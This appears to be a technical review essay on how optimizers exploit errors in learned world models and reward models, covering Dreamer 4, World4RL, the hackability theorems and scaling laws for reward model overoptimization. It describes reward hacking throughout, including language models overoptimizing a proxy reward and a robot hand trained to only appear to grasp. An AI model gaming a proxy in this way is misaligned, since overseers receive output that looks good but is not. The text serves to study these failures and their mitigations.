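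In another experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber tested a simple version of the idea by training the same three-part system to drive a car around randomly generated tracks. This time they scored each controller in the real racing environment and used the forward model only as a source of h. A controller that received z alone averaged 632 ± 251 points over 100 tracks. One that received both z and h averaged 906 ± 21, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. The forward model had learned from random driving and had no information about the reward, yet adding h raised the score substantially. The controller could read h but could not send signals into the model.

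In the Doom experiment, by contrast, the controller learned from the model's predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledged that this approach was closer to the systems of 1990 than to the 2015 proposal.

### How the failure got its name

A section heading in the 2015 report describes the controller as "Learning to Exploit" its world model, meaning that it learns to make good use of the model. By 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber were using "exploit" to mean cheating, and wrote of a tradeoff between "realism and exploitability".

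According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term "model exploitation" has no single origin. Since at least the early 2010s, researchers had written about "model bias" and "compounding error", ideas from control theory. Later in the decade, many researchers turned to learned models to reduce the large amount of data that deep reinforcement learning needed. These models were unreliable where data were scarce, and researchers began to describe controllers as "exploiting" those regions, as Kurutach and colleagues did in their 2018 paper on ensembles. The term "model exploitation" became established after the Doom work and Janner and colleagues' 2019 paper on short rollouts. The offline methods that penalize uncertainty followed in 2020.

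The same history cites Schneider's 1996 paper as an earlier use of "exploit". In its title, at least, the word is meant favourably, because the system makes good use of uncertainty estimates. Atkeson's 1997 warning described the failure plainly but without the modern phrase "model exploitation", so searching for that phrase can easily miss it.

"Planner overfitting" refers to a planner finding false shortcuts in a learned model, and "the sim-to-real gap" to controllers failing when they move from a simulator to a physical robot. Economists have known a similar problem since 1976 as the Lucas critique, which holds that a policy based on an estimated model can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. That case is somewhat different, because the model may have been accurate until the policy changed how people behaved.

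### Dreamer 4

The approach used in the Doom experiment now works on much larger problems. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. Its goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It first had to gather wood, make tools and mine several materials.

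Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's 2-billion-parameter world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play by human contractors. They then extended the network to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks on the way to a diamond. Finally, they froze the world model and improved the controller by reinforcement learning on predicted rollouts that started from situations in the recordings. Learned reward and value functions scored the rollouts, so no part of the score came from the real game. The discount factor of 0.997 gave an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play.

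Several design choices limit how far the controller can exploit the model. The most direct is a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Hafner and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the controller that imitates the players, which they called the behavioural prior. During reinforcement learning they added to the training loss

0.3 · KL(π ‖ π_prior)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new controller's action probabilities π are from those of the copy. If the new controller always takes an action that the copy takes half the time, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 2, or 0.2. If the copy takes that action once in a thousand times, the penalty is 2.1. MOPO penalizes actions where the model seems uncertain. This prior instead penalizes actions that people rarely took, so it needs no estimate of the model's uncertainty.

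Hafner and colleagues also used different recordings to train the controller and the model's predictions. Half of the controller's training data were successful attempts at one of the tasks, but they trained the prediction of future frames only on an unselected sample, "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose an action works in 10% of all recorded attempts. If half the examples of it came only from successful attempts, the model would learn that it works 55% of the time, and the controller would learn to rely on it.

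Another safeguard hides the agent's task from the model, so that only actions can directly change the predicted future. Without it, the model might learn that a player whose task is to mine iron usually ends up with iron, and then predict success whatever the agent does. Hafner and colleagues called this separation crucial. They also added slight noise to the earlier frames that the model receives, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own predictions.

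The learning rule may also offer some protection. It uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose it to treat all tasks equally and avoid rescaling rewards, but it should also prevent a huge false reward from having more influence than a small one. This matters if prediction errors have heavy tails.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each in a new random world with no items at the start. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent based on Gemma 3, a general model of images and language, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, or about seven times. That was the first time an agent had done so from recordings alone, but the rate is uncertain because there were so few successes.

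Reinforcement learning inside the model improved on the imitating controller throughout, and most on the hardest steps. This is good evidence that the model was accurate enough to raise true return, but it doesn't show how much the controller exploited the model's errors. The paper's main text gives success rates in the real game but not the rates the model predicted, so we can't calculate the gap between them. The main comparisons also don't include a version without the behavioural prior, so we can't tell how much exploitation the prior prevented.

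Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model separately. In one test, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall, and succeeded in 14. The person completed five in an earlier model called Oasis, which tended to fill in large structures after a few blocks were placed. A controller rewarded for building a wall could earn the reward there by placing a few blocks, much as the Doom controller earned points by making fireballs disappear. Another test compared generated videos with real ones, using actions from a fixed controller that imitated human players. Neither test used an optimizer, so neither covers the unusual actions that one might find.

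The model still has weaknesses that an optimizer could exploit. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the inventory sometimes change over time. The inventory flaw seems especially risky because the tasks consist largely of obtaining items.

An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it learned from 100 million steps in the real game, or about 1,400 hours of play. Unlike Dreamer 4, it could test its mistaken predictions in the game during training. The two results are hard to compare because the earlier agent used simpler crafting actions and could read its inventory directly. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective data from the real game as a future improvement, which is essentially what Atkeson's robot collected after each failed swing.

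### Robot policies refined inside video models

Robotics researchers use a similar method because letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error is slow and can be dangerous. *World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot controller trained to imitate expert demonstrations and improves it inside a frozen video model, which predicts the next camera image from recent images and actions. The video model is a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise from it in steps. A second network, the reward classifier, classifies each predicted image as showing success or not.

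An error in either the video model or the classifier can produce a false success. The video model might show a cube in the gripper after a grasp that would have missed, or the classifier might accept an image that only resembles success.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this partly through the training data. They trained the video model on expert demonstrations, runs of the imitating controller and random actions. This mixture resembles Ross and Bagnell's, but Jiang and colleagues collected all the data for World4RL before reinforcement learning began, so a controller that changes a lot during training can still reach states the data don't cover. They also trained the classifier on runs of the imitating controller so that it could learn to recognize the states this controller actually reaches.

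Jiang and colleagues also limited the controller's exploration. The controller draws each action from a bell curve, whose standard deviation can grow to e², or about 7.4, in a common implementation. They capped it at 1, which keeps the actions closer to the training data. This is the opposite of Schmidhuber's adaptive randomness. Random exploration helps when the environment can correct the model, but inside a frozen model it mostly leads the controller to places where the predictions are unreliable.

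World4RL raised success rates by 16 percentage points in simulation and 25 points on real robots. As with Dreamer 4, these are gains in actual performance, so training in the model helped overall. Jiang and colleagues justified their safeguards by arguing that optimization in a learned model "inevitably" encounters unfamiliar actions, which makes training unstable. They measured how closely the video model's images and videos resembled real ones and how often the controller succeeded. Neither measure shows how much the controller exploited the model's errors, because neither compares predicted success with actual success.

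*World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), argues that a convincing video doesn't show that the model has captured the effects of a robot's actions, or that its predictions help the robot choose better ones. It traces several current safeguards to earlier systems and draws four practical requirements from them: uncertainty estimates, short predictions, attention to value and regular contact with real experience. As published, Dreamer 4 and World4RL rely mainly on staying close to the training data instead of estimating uncertainty, and neither corrects its model with real experience while the controller learns.

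### Planning by gradient through visual models

Other systems use a visual model to choose actions directly. Wang and colleagues trace this line of work to Deep Visual Foresight, which predicted future camera pixels for different robot actions and replanned repeatedly. A later system, PlaNet, predicted compact internal states instead, so it could plan without generating each image.

Some recent planners improve their actions by passing gradients through a deep world model, and researchers have compared the predicted results with the true ones. Agrawal and colleagues found a clear gap between the two with a gradient planner, and their best safeguard was to train the model on perturbed data. *Dream-MPC*, which plans over a short horizon, found little difference on the one task it checked.

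Sommer and Schilling instead found the false grasps by inspecting failures. This catches only the errors that somebody notices, and it doesn't measure how much the model overrates a plan on average.

### What scale has changed

Brody's next-state model learned from 200 seconds of simulated motion and represented each state with a handful of numbers. Dreamer 4 learned from gameplay about 46,000 times as long and receives video frames of 360 by 640 pixels. It has 2 billion parameters, about 330 times as many as the two networks that simulated Doom combined. This increase in data and model size has made it possible to train controllers for tasks with thousands of steps, in worlds too complicated to describe by hand.

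Today's models also make errors that people can easily see on a screen, such as a fireball that vanishes, a wall that builds itself or a cube that sticks to a robot arm. RENEW depends on visible errors like these. People needed a special analysis to find a wrong derivative in a network from 1990.

An evolutionary algorithm trained the Doom controller, and the controllers in Dreamer 4 and World4RL learn from the scores of sampled rollouts which actions to repeat. None of these methods needs the model's derivatives with respect to the action, so the derivative problem that Jordan and Jacobs worried about now mainly affects systems that pass gradients through the model. Both kinds of system are still prone to selecting whatever the model overrates.

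The basic procedure resembles Nguyen and Widrow's, but theirs was safer in one respect, because the final error came from the truck's true equations. In Dreamer 4 and World4RL, learned networks supply both the predicted states and the rewards.

The most important protection, keeping the controller close to human behaviour, is also old. Atkeson's planner stayed near a movement that a person had demonstrated, and Dreamer 4's controller is penalized for actions that human players rarely took. This constraint is necessary even with thousands of hours of data, because people seldom record themselves doing pointless things, which leaves the model little evidence of what those things would do. Dreamer 4's success therefore supports combining a large model with this constraint. None of these experiments tests whether a larger model is harder to exploit without it.

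## Is it the same failure as exploiting an imperfect reward?

Because Dreamer 4 learns from predicted rewards as well as predicted states, its training can go wrong in two ways. The forward model may predict the wrong state for an action, or the reward may overrate the state the action really leads to. Optimizing against a wrong reward is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The game itself determined where the boat went, so the error was entirely in the reward.

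A controller's return depends on both ingredients:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. R is the reward, and F is the discounted number of times that controller π takes action a in state s. An error in the forward model distorts F, and an error in the reward distorts R. If a controller reaches a state 5 times and receives a reward of 2 each time, its return is 10. The estimated return becomes 20 if the model wrongly predicts 10 visits, or if the reward function wrongly gives 4 per visit. The optimizer uses only the total, so it favours the controller equally in both cases.

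The two errors differ mathematically, however. The return is linear in the rewards, so raising one reward by 2 changes the return twice as much as raising it by 1. Changing a transition probability does not have a proportional effect on the return, because it affects how often the controller reaches every later state. Probabilities also can't be negative and must add up to 1, while rewards can be any numbers.

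### Some pair is always in the wrong order

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapted this definition to forward models. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A stated reward that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A stated reward that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

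The unhackable reward becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one controller cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The stated reward is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, but their value to the owner is 0.5 and 1.

If the set of controllers is rich enough, a learned model ranks at least one pair of them in the wrong order, unless it ranks them all exactly as the environment does or gives them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proved this in 2026 with a single theorem that also covers rewards, for which Skalse and colleagues had proved the corresponding result in 2022.

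To state this formally, let J and Ĵ be the true and predicted returns on a set of controllers. A return is trivial if it is the same for every controller in the set, and two returns are equivalent if they rank the set identically. Suppose the set contains an open subset, which means that it includes some controller together with every small change to that controller's action probabilities. If J and Ĵ are neither trivial nor equivalent, the set contains controllers A and B with

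J(A) > J(B) and Ĵ(A) < Ĵ(B)

The proof compares the gradients of the true and predicted returns. Suppose a controller has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Raising p increases the true return at a rate of 3 and the predicted return at a rate of 1. Raising q increases them at rates of 1 and 2. The model correctly predicts that raising either one helps. But lowering p by one small unit and raising q by two changes the predicted return by −1 + 4 = 3 units and the true return by −3 + 2 = −1. A similar trade-off exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point the same way throughout a small region, the two returns must rank controllers the same way everywhere, because with finitely many states each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour elsewhere.

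The theorem also applies if one considers only controllers within a fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, so an engineer can't avoid the problem by ignoring bad or very random controllers.

But the theorem guarantees only that a wrongly ranked pair of controllers exists. In the example, an optimizer that follows the gradient of predicted return would raise p by one unit for every two units it raises q. This would raise the true return by 5, so the optimizer would not make the harmful trade-off at that point. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for how much the wrongly ranked controllers differ. Skalse and colleagues similarly caution that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

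Restricting the set of controllers can avoid the problem. In the three-state task discussed earlier, the controllers differ only in how often they choose one of two actions. One model of that task moves every transition probability 30% of the way towards a uniform distribution, which makes it wrong almost everywhere, but it still ranks these controllers correctly.

### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

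The same paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose controller A earns a higher return than controller B in the environment, but a lower one in the model. The proof keeps the true environment and defines a new reward R′ for each action in each state, equal to the number of times B takes that action there minus the number of times A does. A still earns more than B under the original reward, but under R′ B earns more than A by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is always positive.

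In the earlier task with an upright and a fallen pole, g was 0.99 and a risky push toppled the pole 1% of the time. Counted with discounting, the safe controller makes 100 safe pushes with the pole upright, and the risky one makes about 50 risky pushes with the pole upright and 50 with it fallen. R′ is therefore −100 for a safe push when the pole is upright and 50 for a risky push in either state. The total discounted reward under R′ is −10,000 for the safe controller and 5,000 for the risky one, so R′ reproduces the model's wrong ranking.

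The theorem shows that reward errors can produce any single reversal that model errors can, but not that an engineer could replace a faulty model with an equivalent faulty reward. The construction uses the model only to pick the pair of controllers, and it would work for any two controllers with different true returns. R′ reverses the same pair as the model but need not match the model's ranking of any other controllers. R′ is also odd because it rewards pushing a pole that has already fallen.

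The converse is false. Suppose there are two actions, and in every state the true reward is 1 for action 1 and the proxy reward is 1 for action 2. One controller always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2.

| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, g = 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Proxy reward, g = 0.9 | 0 | 10 |

The rewards rank the controllers in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no error in a forward model could reverse either ranking, because neither controller's return depends on which states it visits. The example only works for controllers that ignore the state. If a controller took action 1 in some states and action 2 in others, its return would depend on the transitions, and an error in the model could make the predicted return wrong.

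### Finite sets of controllers

Skalse and colleagues found a more hopeful result for finite sets of controllers, such as all the deterministic controllers in a task with finitely many states and actions. For any true reward, some proxy ranks the controllers differently without reversing the order of any pair.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its exact opposite, which reverses the order of every pair of policies. Each pair has to tie before it reverses, so the proof stops at the first tie. The proxy at that point no longer distinguishes between the two tied policies, but it has not reversed the order of any pair.

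This argument requires that the controllers' visit counts not all lie on one line, a condition the original paper left out. If they do, every pair ties at the same moment, and the proxy at that moment is useless. The simplest case is a set of two controllers. A proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives a different but safe ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added the condition and called the correction minor.

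*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable for a set of just two controllers, a reference controller and the one that is optimal for the proxy. This means that if the proxy ranks the optimized controller above the reference, the optimized controller is at least as good under the true reward. The guarantee is modest but useful because it covers the controller that an engineer would deploy.

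The proof for finite sets of controllers doesn't work for forward models. It relies on gradually changing a reward into its opposite, which is possible because rewards can be any numbers, but a transition probability has no opposite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a task with three controllers where no model has a different but safe ranking of them. Each episode is equally likely to start in state X or state Y. Action 1 earns 1 in X, and action 2 earns 1 in Y.

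| Controller | Return at g = 0.9, under any model |
|---|---|
| Action 1 in X, action 2 in Y | 10 |
| Action 1 in both | Between 0.5 and 9.5 |
| Action 2 in X, action 1 in Y | 0 |

Every possible model ranks the three controllers identically. The paper presents this as bad news, but it means that even a terrible model would lead to the right choice among them. The example shows that the theorem about rewards has no exact counterpart for models, but not that finite sets of controllers make wrong models dangerous. It is still an open question which tasks and finite sets allow a model that is wrong but safe.

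Both papers assume finitely many states and actions. The cart and pole have continuous states, and Dreamer 4 receives only images of its world, so the theorems don't strictly apply to either. A proof for continuous states might also cover controllers that observe only part of the state, since one can treat a controller's beliefs about the hidden part as a continuous state. The condition on the set of controllers may also fail. The Doom controller, for example, probably had too few weights to vary its behaviour independently in every situation.

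### What happens to learned reward models

Companies often train language models with a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model (the controller here) learns to write answers that score well. Measuring how badly this can fail requires the true reward at every stage, and asking people each time is expensive.

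In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these. They then optimized against a proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They scored the results with the gold model.

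They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and the formula still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

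If the proxy's errors were independent of the gold score and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with more optimization instead of peaking and then falling, just as it kept rising when the controller chose among pushes of varying quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data, so the proxy learns to reward length even where extra length no longer helps. This is similar to a pole model whose training data doesn't include the end of the track.

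Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model used in most of these experiments, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on the KL divergence did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. If it also held for Dreamer 4, that system's penalty for departing from human behaviour would help by limiting how far the controller moves, not by steering it in a better direction.

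*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with the true reward estimated by how often GPT-4 judged the answers better. A quadratic formula in d fitted about as well, so this is weak evidence for the exact shape. But the rise and fall in true reward evidently don't require an explicit reward model.

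Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of data limits the gain. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the gain over the original language model is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others. The best the optimizer can do is therefore to find the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the gain from having more candidates grows slowly, as it did with the pushes. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the bound is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Multiplying the data by 500 raises the ceiling by less than 40%.

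To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the peak gold score on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 stored answers to each. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out fast growth but don't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for this proxy. For the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(ln M).

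The allowed divergence K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and going further risks overoptimization. This is much like lengthening the planning horizon only as the forward model's data grow. The formula describes the peak in the gold score but not how fast the score falls after it. Aouad and colleagues also chose among stored answers instead of training a language model, and the gold model is only a substitute for human judgement.

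The remedies are similar too. Reviewing earlier work, Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles of reward models and pessimistic adjustments reduce the harm. They also cite a proof that a controller trained on a plain estimate of the reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data cover the right behaviour. MOPO and MOReL also rely on pessimism.

### Robots evolved in a simulator

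Optimizers also exploit handwritten models. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, from equations whose constants they fitted to measurements of the real robot. An evolutionary algorithm then developed neural networks to control the simulated robot in two tasks, moving around quickly without hitting obstacles and approaching a lamp.

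They ran the simulator with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that much. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Match, avoiding obstacles | Match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
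| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Without noise, one network learned to circle the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. This scored well in the simulator, where the robot responded identically every time. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course and hit objects on the side where its network could not detect them.

Controllers could also exploit too much noise in a simulator. One light-seeking network received no useful signal from its two sensors when the robot faced the lamp directly. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations often pushed both signals high enough to drive the robot forward. This happened too rarely on the real robot, which jittered on the spot and sometimes backed away into a wall.

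This complicates the lesson from Doom, where slightly more randomness than the model had learned gave the best result. Adding noise removes tricks that need precision but also allows new ones that depend on the noise. Jakobi and colleagues had suggested that extra noise might hide a simulator's other faults, but they called the evidence for this inconclusive. The scores are subjective and there were only five runs per setting, but the two failed networks show clearly how the optimizer used the simulator's errors.

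### Proteins designed against a learned score

Protein engineers face the problem without any rollouts, so errors can't compound over time and there is no horizon to shorten. A network trained on laboratory measurements predicts how strongly a protein will bind to a target, and a search proposes amino acid sequences with high predictions. A protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, so even a million measurements leave nearly all of them untested. The selection effect remains, because the search tends to favor sequences whose binding the network overestimates. The usual protections are to stay near measured sequences and to penalize candidates with uncertain predictions.

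The learned score can also be the wrong goal. A protein may bind as strongly as predicted and still make a poor medicine, for example because it is toxic. A laboratory test of binding would reveal an error in the network's prediction but not a flaw in the goal.

### Does acting expose the error?

The protein example suggests a practical difference between the two failures. When a controller acts in the environment, it observes the true next state, so an error in the forward model shows up as a failed prediction. For example, a pole that the model predicted would stay up for 200 steps falls after 40. An error in the reward doesn't cause a failed prediction. The boat's reward counts the power-ups it collects, and its predicted and actual scores can agree perfectly. The error shows up only if somebody also checks whether the boat finishes the race.

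This difference holds for the boat, but it doesn't separate all model errors from all reward errors.

| Error | What would reveal it | Is running the controller enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts that a falling pole stays up | The recorded next state | Yes |
| The reward model mispredicts which answers people prefer | New human comparisons | No, people must also judge the new answers |
| People prefer answers that only look right | A separate measure of what they wanted | No |
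| The model omits something the sensors can't detect | A better sensor | No |

Gao and colleagues discuss the two middle cases. Periodically collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model works like refitting a forward model. If the optimization covers a total distance d in k rounds, their formula predicts a gain of β · d · ln k in the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. The gain comes entirely from the β term, which they attribute to unfamiliar answers, so retraining does not reduce the harm from ordinary noise in the proxy.

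New comparisons can't correct the human labelers' mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Every new label from the same viewpoint could reward the same trick. Their experiments leave this problem out because they define the gold model's score as the true reward.

Errors in a forward model can go undetected in the same way. If the sensors on the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian didn't detect the person beneath it, the recorded data could match the model's predictions even though the model was badly wrong. Errors about actions the controller never tries also stay hidden, as in deadlock.

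Some rewards, however, are easy to check. The real game shows whether Dreamer 4 has obtained an iron pickaxe, so running the controller there would expose errors in the learned reward as readily as errors in the predicted frames. This kind of check works only when the environment, as the sensors record it, contains the right answer. It usually does for a next state, but it often doesn't for a reward that stands for what somebody wanted, and then a person has to supply the answer.
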